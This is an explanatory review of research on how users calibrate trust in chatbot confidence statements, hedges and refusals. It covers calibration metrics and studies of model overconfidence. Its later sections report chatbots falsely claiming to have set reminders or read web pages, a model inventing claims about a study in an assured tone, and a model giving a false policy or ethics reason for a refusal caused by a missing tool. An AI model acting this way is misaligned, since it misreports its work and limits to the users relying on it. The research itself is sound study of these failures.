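# How Users Calibrate Trust in Language Model Refusals and Expressed Uncertainty

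## What does it mean to trust a chatbot by the right amount?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system on a given task and how reliable the system is on that task. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies to requests. A wrong answer from an LLM often reads as smoothly as a right one, so a user who doesn't already know the subject will find little in the answer itself to judge it by. The user can also look at signals around the answer, such as a "probably", a percentage, a refusal or a line of small print.

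Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet. The reply may be a flat yes, a yes followed by "but I'm not certain", or a refusal to give medical advice. The person then has to decide whether to act on the reply, check it with a pharmacist, or drop the question.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users wrote next in 368,644 exchanges from real conversations where the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user went on without comment, which Biswas and Lin count as accepting the answer, though some of these people may have looked it up elsewhere. We can't tell from this figure whether people check too little, because that depends on how many of the answers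 were wrong, which can't be determined from the transcripts.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or sending an email that the chatbot drafted. Trust and reliance often don't match. Someone in a hurry may act on advice that seems doubtful, and someone else may trust a tool but still do the job by hand because setting it up takes longer. Lee and See point to workload and self-confidence as influences on reliance that are separate from trust in the machine.

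Users overtrust a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrust it when their trust falls short. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding behaviours: misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Chatbots have been misused too: in *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting legal authorities that an AI system had made up. Disuse leaves less of a record because ignoring a correct answer doesn't lead to a court case.

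Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, is a much-studied form of misuse. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in experts as well as beginners. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and of omission, where they miss a problem that the system failed to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The AI was fake, and the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build its credibility, so these figures can't be applied directly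 to clinics. A trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how a doctor responds to a single wrong suggestion.

A single level of trust is rarely right, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity to calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular time or the system as a whole. Both matter more for a chatbot than for an autopilot, because people use the same chatbot for grammar, tax law and drug doses. A user who trusts it moderately on all three may have about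 the right level of trust on average but the wrong level for each task.

The right amount of trust also depends on the user. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who judge a diagnostic system by whether it will do better than they would alone. A novice might reasonably trust it at 85% accuracy, while an expert might want 95%.

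Studies often measure trust less precisely than these definitions require. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still records trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so both must be measured. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that tests of calibrated trust and tests of appropriate reliance usually use the same procedure, in which researchers vary how good the tool is and measure how much people rely on it. A result about "trust" may therefore be a result about behaviour, so it helps to check what the participants did.

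### The signals a user meets

Six kinds of signal recur in chatbot use, and only some of them concern the accuracy of an answer.

| Signal | Typical wording | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | "I can't give instructions for that." | The model's rules or training forbid the request |
| Inability statement | "I can't open that link." | The model lacks the skill, tool or access |
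| Abstention | "I don't know who designed that building." | The model does not know, or the question has no answer |
| Hedge | "The deadline is probably Friday." | Doubt about this answer, in words |
| Stated confidence | "I'm 70% sure it's Friday." | Doubt about this answer, as a number |
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | A general notice that accompanies every answer |

The wording of a response often doesn't show which kind it is. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" could be a policy refusal, an inability statement or an abstention. Researchers have the same difficulty. Biswas and Lin searched for refusals by matching text patterns, and their category covers requests declined for any reason.

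Lee and See distinguish a system's performance (what it does and how well) from its purpose (what its designers meant it for). A hedge or an abstention is evidence about performance, while a policy refusal is mainly evidence about purpose. A model may refuse a question it could have answered well, so someone who takes the refusal as a sign of incompetence forms a false belief about the system, even though the refusal was appropriate.

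### When a warning carries information

A signal helps only if it appears at different rates on right and wrong answers and the user reads it correctly. In Schlicker and colleagues' more detailed account, the system must provide cues that are relevant, meaning that they correlate with its actual reliability, and available to the user, who must notice them and give them the right weight. Many cues sway people without being relevant. Schlicker and colleagues mention humanlike design, which can raise trust although a designer could add it to any system, good or bad. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) recommends that developers watch for prominent cues of this kind.

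The relevance of a warning such as "I'm not sure about this" can be measured by how many times more common it is on wrong answers than on right ones. This ratio determines how much the warning should change a user's trust. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and attaches a warning to 20 of the 100, of which 12 are wrong. Flagged answers are then wrong 60% of the time, while the 80 unflagged answers contain the other eight errors and are wrong 10% of the time. The warning appears on 12 of the 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%), so it is six times as common on wrong answers. Before the user sees the warning, the odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by six gives 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance that the flagged answer is wrong.

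Now suppose that only 4 of the 20 flagged answers are wrong, along with 16 of the other 80. Both groups have a 20% error rate, so the ratio is one and a warning doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. The chatbot gives the same number of warnings in the same words as before, but they now carry no information. A user can tell the two chatbots apart only by finding out which answers were right.

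Even the informative warning helps only if the user acts on it. A user who checks all 20 flagged answers, and whose checks never fail, catches 12 of the 20 errors, while checking 20 answers at random would catch four on average. Someone who throws the flagged answers away avoids the same 12 errors but loses eight right answers. Someone who has learned to skim past warnings keeps all 20 errors. It is also a mistake to treat the lack of a warning as a guarantee, because one in ten unflagged answers is wrong.

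The chance that a warning marks a real error depends on how often the system errs. Suppose warnings still appear on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, but the model is now right 98% of the time. In 1,000 answers there are 20 errors, of which 12 carry a warning, and 980 right answers, of which 98 carry one. Only 12 of the 110 warnings, about 11%, mark a real error. Parasuraman and Riley saw the same pattern in alarm systems. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. As a chatbot improves, its users may grow tired of its warnings even if it flags the same shares of wrong and right answers as before.

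A standing disclaimer accompanies all 20 wrong answers and all 80 right ones, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most it can shift users' trust in all the answers together, and it may not do even that. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change users' trust.

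A fuller warning can lower trust without making people feel better able to judge when to use a chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment on health questions with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual one-line notice, while the others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of LLMs with an example conversation. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice alone and 2.73 after the cards. Participants' self-rated confidence in deciding when to use an LLM for health information did not differ reliably between the groups (3.97 and 3.85). The experiment did not compare trust with the chatbot's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the lower trust was more appropriate.

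### Calibration and discrimination in the model

When a model states its confidence as a number, it can be graded on calibration and discrimination, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. Model calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers at each confidence level. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their average level.

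A model that attaches "80%" to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. That number may help a person decide whether to use the chatbot for questions of this kind, but it cannot help them decide which answers to check, because the wrong answers carry the same "80%" as the right ones.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

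ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, accₖ is the share of those answers that were right, and confₖ is their average stated confidence. A perfect score is zero. The model that always gives 80% fills a single bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.80, so it scores zero.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The constant 80% confidence produces only ties, so it scores 0.5. In the 100-answer example, the informative warning, treated as a two-level signal, scores 0.75, and the uninformative one scores 0.5.

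The reverse case is a model that assigns 99% confidence to each of its 80 right answers and 90% to each of its 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is poor because every answer it marks 90% is false. With five-point bins, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.19. (With ten-point bins, both groups fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.17, so ECE figures are comparable only when the bins are the same.) Users who take these numbers at face value will accept nearly everything, including the errors, while those who have learned that "90%" from this model means "wrong" could avoid every mistake. Good discrimination is therefore useful even when calibration is bad, but only to people who have had the chance to learn what the model's confidence levels mean in practice.

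Calibration is harder to measure for hedges like "probably" than for numerical confidence. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), someone must first assign the hedge a percentage, and the user may have a different one in mind.

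## Do a chatbot's stated confidence and hedges track how often it is right?

A chatbot's stated confidence and hedges only partly track how often it is right. Chatbots usually state more confidence than their accuracy supports, by a margin that varies with the model and the task. With some models, lower stated confidence is still a good sign that the answer is wrong. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be a better indicator of accuracy than which phrase it uses.

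### Percentages on hard and easy questions

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the flagship models of six companies on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, including credit memos, committee minutes and fund rules. Most questions required a model to link facts from several files. One required finding the version of a fund's rules in force on a given date and checking whether those rules allowed a certain kind of investment. The models searched the files with software tools and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files available and three times with those files mixed with irrelevant ones.

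The table covers the buried runs, and only the answers to which a model gave a confidence of 90 or more.

| Model | Answers stated at 90 or above | Average stated confidence | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 118 of 123 | 98% | 81% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81 of 118 | 94% | 89% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 85 of 122 | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 76 of 123 | 94% | 93% |
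| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 103 of 114 | 99% | 80% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 101 of 123 | 97% | 78% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Muse-Spark 1.2 stated 97% to 99% on sets of answers of which about one in five was wrong. The other three models came closer in this band but did worse in the next one down. When Qwen3.8-Max stated a confidence in the 80s it was right 58% of the time, and Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 were right about 65% of the time. (Each of these figures rests on only about 25 answers.)

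GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence barely changed even when it ran out of searches. In 25 of its 123 buried runs, it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had. It was right in 11 of those 25 runs (44%), compared with 88% of the rest. Yet it gave a confidence below 90 in only five of the 123 runs, so its confidence was 90 or above in at least 20 of the 25 runs that were cut short.

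The same number can also mean different things on different tasks. Sánchez gave five of the six models a much easier quiz on reading values off pictures of charts. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence on the charts was 98% and it was right 97% of the time, which is almost perfect calibration. On the buried documents, it again averaged about 98% but was right 79% of the time. Fable 5 averaged 89% on the charts and was right 97% of the time, so it was underconfident. On the documents, it averaged about the same confidence but was right about 80% of the time. Someone who had learned to interpret either model's percentages from easy questions would have overestimated its accuracy on the hard ones.

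Some of the overconfidence in these figures comes from the grading. The original grader checked each answer for an expected piece of text, so it marked some right answers wrong because they were in a different form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under that scoring, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence in the buried runs, and 120 of them (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional revised scoring, there were fewer wrong answers and the share fell to about 50%. The revised scoring also has errors. Sánchez checked 34 answers that it had changed from wrong to right and found that four should have stayed wrong. The table uses the original scoring, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than it shows. With 41 questions, the differences between models are also too uncertain to rank them.

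A single confidence percentage for a whole answer may be little help to someone who needs to know which sentence to check, because the answer may mix true and false statements. Sánchez describes one working session in which Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results alongside three invented claims about how the study worked, all in the same assured tone. This was only one session, so it can't show how often this happens.

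### Can a model tell in advance whether it will succeed?

Users also need to decide whether to give a chatbot a task at all. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt each one. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still tended to give higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the two, although more capable Claude models were. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

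Models do not necessarily judge their chances of success better once they have started a task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

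More recent models have the same bias to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large model, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer to set up services, process data or repair code. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Tmax-9B overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

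Models that state the same confidence can have very different success rates. On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates weren't all this inflated. On another task, it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

Models are only moderately good at the related skill of judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and took the attempt it rated most likely to have worked. On the easier set of tasks, a random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's choices from its own attempts 54%. Asking a chatbot whether its finished work is right can therefore give some information, but a "yes" is far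 from proof.

### Do models decline when a mistake would be costly?

A model could make up for imperfect answers by declining when it is likely to be wrong and the stakes are high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by writing the stakes into the prompt. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points, where λ went as high as 100. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

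c − λ(1 − c).

This is above zero only when c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 50% if the penalty is 1, above 91% if it is 10, and above 99% if it is 100.

The penalty had little effect on how often the models answered or on their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, they still answered nearly everything, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined most questions. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, though answering requires at least 91% confidence at a penalty of 10 and more at higher penalties. Its decision to answer or decline matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. Adding an instruction to use the confidence figure when deciding made almost no difference.

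Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. This raised all ten models' scores on the exam, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Using the stated confidence helped by reducing the number of answers, but it was still too high to identify the few questions worth answering at those stakes.

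Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to accept or decline programming jobs were broadly consistent with their own estimates of success. The models were offered a series of nine jobs, one at a time, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. These stakes correspond to a penalty of 1, and Wang and colleagues also found fairly consistent decisions at penalties up to 5, so the two studies agree at low stakes. When the penalty is low, an overconfident model that answers everything is acting in line with its stated confidence. Its decisions conflict with that confidence only when the penalty calls for more confidence than it has stated.

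Feedback helped some models in the job experiment. The experimenters chose jobs so that each model could solve half of them, and each model could see the results of its earlier jobs. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers and making a profit. It had started turning down more jobs, but had not become better at telling which ones it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite their earlier failures in the same conversation.

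### What confidence lies behind "probably"?

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimate the confidence behind a hedge by checking how consistently a model gives the same answer. They reason that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it uses the word the same way each time.

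Suppose a model replies, "I think the bridge opened in 1932." Liu and Cohan put the same question to the model 20 more times. A second model compares each new answer with the original sentence and scores it 0 if the two agree, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The confidence behind the sentence is one minus the average of these scores:

conf(s) = 1 − (1/20) × Σₖ xₖ

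If 14 of the new answers agree, five give another year and one is unclear, the scores add up to 5.5 and the confidence is 1 − 5.5/20, or about 0.73. Liu and Cohan repeat this for every sentence in which the model used "I think" on a given set of questions, and take the average as the confidence behind "I think" for that model and that kind of question. They calculate a separate average for sentences with no hedge in the same way.

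This measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true. A model that gives the same false date 20 times gets a confidence of 1. The instructions also required precise hedging, with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may not apply to the hedges a chatbot produces unprompted.

Liu and Cohan applied the method to 13 models and 11 datasets, which covered subjects such as trivia, science and common sense. Within a dataset, a phrase had a fairly stable meaning. Its average confidence in one part of the data differed from the confidence behind individual sentences in the other part by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who has worked out what "I think" means when a chatbot answers trivia questions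 knows less about what it means when the same chatbot answers science questions.

The order of the phrases looked more stable across datasets, but much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge, which tended to sit apart from the rest. If "certainly" went with more confidence than "possibly" on one dataset, it usually did on the others. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between the rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B.

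The phrases also differed little in the confidence they stood for. Within a dataset, the typical spread of their confidence values was only 8% to 29% of the average value, even though the confidence behind individual sentences ran from near 0 to near 1. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest errors of any model, but it also tied with one other model for the smallest spread, so its low errors may partly reflect phrases that all stood for much the same confidence. Noticing that a chatbot has hedged is therefore probably more useful to a reader than weighing "likely" against "I believe".

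### How do readers translate hedges into chances?

A model could use hedges consistently and still mislead readers who interpret them differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty, 80 in each of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer seemed to convey.

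The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. For about 11% of the answers, including "I guess d" in English, the speakers' ranges fell into separate groups that did not overlap. Converting "probably" into a single figure such as 70% therefore hides a good deal of disagreement. The study's figures may understate this disagreement, because Terranova and colleagues removed participants who gave very low numbers to confident phrases or very high numbers to doubtful ones.

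The values also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain phrases higher than other groups did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain phrases lower. Each language had only seven to ten participants, and the phrases were not translations of one another, so the differences may come from the wording as well as from the people. Participants rated only what a phrase seemed to mean, not whether they would act on it.

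With these ratings, Terranova and colleagues could compare hedges with other signals of confidence. They gave 23 open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language and measured four signals:

- **Token probability:** the probability that the model's calculations assign to the letter of its chosen answer.
- **Consistency:** the share of ten repeated answers that agree.
- **Hedge:** a phrase chosen by the model, converted into a range of chances with the help of the speakers' ratings.
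- **Stated confidence:** a percentage given by the model.

Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by consistency, hedges and then stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was too small to be sure of. Lower accuracy in the other languages explained only part of this gap.

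Which signal is better calibrated depends on the type of question. In a smaller test, five of the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing a letter. Hedges then had a slightly lower calibration error than token probability (0.49 against 0.54), although both were very poorly calibrated. With a written answer, token probability reflects how predictable the wording is as well as whether the content is right. These models had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and were much smaller than the flagships Sánchez tested. The results therefore don't show that a flagship's hedges are better calibrated than its percentages.

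### Why do models overstate their confidence?

One common explanation is that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Wang and colleagues, citing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), suggest that training methods and leaderboards don't produce models that take risk into account.

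Training can create the same incentive, because developers often reward a model whenever its final answer passes an automatic check for correctness. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, point out that such a reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so a model's calibration can get worse as its accuracy improves.

Sarfati and colleagues attribute to Damani and colleagues a proposed remedy, which is to include the model's stated confidence in its reward. The penalty is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. If it states 70%, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, for an average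 of 0.21. This is the lowest possible average, so the model does best by stating the actual chance that its answer is right.

The explanation is logically sound, but the evidence that it accounts for current chatbots' overconfidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues observed that models answer regardless of the penalty, and training that never penalizes errors could well produce this behavior. However, they studied finished models and did not vary the training. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for confident errors and one without, and compare them.

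Another explanation is that chatbots may learn to sound sure because the people who rate their replies like assured answers. Developers use these ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Terranova and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues for the claim that reward models tend to favour high confidence.

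Terranova and colleagues' own results only partly fit this explanation. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns them into assistants. Tuning made token probability and consistency less well calibrated, as the explanation would suggest, but it improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages, which are the signals users see. The researchers attribute this improvement to the tuned models' greater ability to follow instructions and use the requested format. Instruction tuning also involves more than human ratings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of raters' preferences.

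Models contain more information about the reliability of their answers than they report. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate, from the internal activity of a model that forecasts world events, whether each forecast was right. The classifiers' estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and the same was true for two other models. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they were trained on forecasts with known outcomes and the stated confidence was not adjusted using such outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a larger forecasting model's confidence was mostly fixed before it wrote out any reasoning, so a long argument before a percentage doesn't show that the argument produced it.

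### When is poorly calibrated confidence still useful?

Overconfident models can still differ widely in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a user had checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90 in Sánchez's buried runs, they would have checked 47 of Qwen3.8-Max's 123 answers and found 27 of its 32 errors. GPT-5.6-sol made fewer errors, but the user would have checked only five of its answers and found four of its 26 errors.

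The AUROC (0.5 for chance, 1 for perfect separation of right and wrong answers) supports the same conclusion. Sánchez doesn't report it, but the numbers of right and wrong answers in each of four confidence bands give rough estimates of 0.85 for Qwen3.8-Max, 0.76 for GLM-5.3, 0.70 for Fable 5, 0.66 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 0.60 for Muse-Spark 1.2 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol. These estimates use the original scoring and ignore differences in confidence within a band, so the true values could be higher or lower.

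A model's low stated confidence can be informative even when its high stated confidence is not. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave a confidence below 90 on only 11 answers, and ten of those were wrong. Another nine answers had no confidence number, and the grader marked all nine wrong. A confidence below 90 was therefore a strong reason to check this model's answer, but 21 of its wrong answers had a confidence of 90 or more.

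Users can also check an answer with a second chatbot, though it may make some of the same errors as the first. Under the original scoring, most of the six models failed on 47% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Under the revised scoring, the figure was 14%. The models' errors were somewhat correlated under both, so agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated sources.

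The evidence on hedges is more mixed. In Liu and Cohan's plots for two models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, wrong answers tended to contain lower-confidence phrases than right answers did. But in Terranova and colleagues' test with written answers, hedges distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

A model's hedges can be improved after it has written them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how confident a reply sounds and corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to earlier answers known to be right or wrong. A language model then rewrites the reply with a hedge that matches the corrected estimate. Across five models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%, although other language models, not people, judged how confident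 the replies sounded. The 58% improvement was on questions of the same kind as those used to fit the formula. To get the same benefit on a new kind of question, someone would first need to check a batch of answers to questions of that kind.

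## What does a refusal reveal about what the model can or will do?

Users often can't tell from a refusal why they didn't get an answer. Suppose someone researching the history of their house asks a chatbot who lived there in 1950 and gets "Sorry, I can't help with that." A privacy rule may cover questions about who lives at an address. The chatbot may be unable to open the old registers, or it may have them but find no entry for the house. It may also have misread the question as an attempt to track down someone who lives there now.

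The useful next step depends on why the chatbot refused. If it misread the question, rewording could help. If it can't access the archive, rewording won't help, but pasting in the register would. Pasting in the register wouldn't get round a rule, however. A user who guesses the wrong cause may abandon a task the chatbot could do, or keep rewording a request it can't fulfil.

### What reasons do models give?

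In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by the reason stated in the reply. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 77% of the replies provided nothing the user had asked for. The table lists their four categories, each with an invented reply to a harmless request for the full lyrics of a recent song. The percentages are for the study's harmful requests and would differ for everyday ones.

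| Stated reason | Invented reply | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Capacity | "I don't have access to the words of that song." | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't let me reproduce whole songs." | 6% |
| Ethics | "Copying out the whole song would be unfair to its writer." | 70% |

The capacity category combines missing tools with missing knowledge, so it includes both inability statements and abstentions. Policy and ethics are also hard to separate. A developer's rules rest partly on ethical judgments, so a model that gives an ethical reason for refusing may also be following a rule it doesn't mention.

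Li and colleagues sorted refusals by their stated reasons and used only harmful requests, so they have no category for refusals based on a misreading. If a photographer asks how to shoot a wedding in poor light and the model declines to help with violence, the wording makes this an ethics-based refusal, even though the photographer never asked for help with violence. Unlike a bare "I can't help with that," the stated reason shows the photographer that the model misread the request and what to reword.

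Models differ widely in how much they explain their refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. In about 2% of all cases, the user would have received an error caused by a separate safety filter instead of a reply from the model. Models also sometimes announced a refusal and then did the task, or said they would help and then didn't, so Li and colleagues had to judge each reply by what it delivered.

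### What happens when the chatbot lacks the tool?

A model's stated reason for refusing can also be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) describes a user who wanted to extract data from a website with a chatbot that had no internet access. The model refused, saying that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the obstacle was its lack of internet access.

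The case comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not search the web, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers could tell when a request needed something it lacked. They used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then reviewed the likely cases by hand. They found 450 conversations with at least one request that seemed to assume an ability the chatbot did not have. Some of these users may have been testing the chatbot rather than mistaken about what it could do.

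O'Brien and colleagues found that the model responded in five ways, some of which show the user more about its limits than others. Users learn the most from an outright refusal, provided the reason given is correct. When one user asked whether the model had run a function, it replied that it could write code but not run it.

A qualified answer reveals only part of what the model can't do. Some users asked for programs to collect data from a particular web page, which the model couldn't see. It made up names for the parts of the page and sometimes added that the real names would depend on how the site was built. Users could tell from this caveat that the program might fail, but not that the model had never seen the page.

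In other conversations, the model steered the user to a different task. Someone who asked for 56 to the power of 79, multiplied by 9,206, received a Python program to calculate it. The program is useful to people who can run it, but others may think the model misunderstood the question. One user who asked for a graph and got code replied that they wanted it drawn in the chat.

When a chatbot falsely claims to have done what a user asked, it misleads the user about what it can do. The chatbot told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call in two days, and gave others supposed findings from web pages it could not open. Some users noticed, including one who objected that the summary of a linked article described a different topic.

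The model often attempted a calculation without mentioning that it had no calculator. In a physics exercise on the temperature of the Earth, it gave 0.6 kelvin instead of the usual 255 kelvin, and the user went on to the next problem. A correct answer can also mislead, because it looks the same as one from a calculator and doesn't show that the model may get harder sums wrong.

Only 138 of the 450 conversations (31%) contained an explicit refusal. The share was 63% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, 36% when they wanted the model to run code, 26% for calculations and 25% for reading web pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models refuse less when compliance is easier to fake. A text-only chatbot can write a plausible summary of a page it hasn't read much more easily than it can fake a picture.

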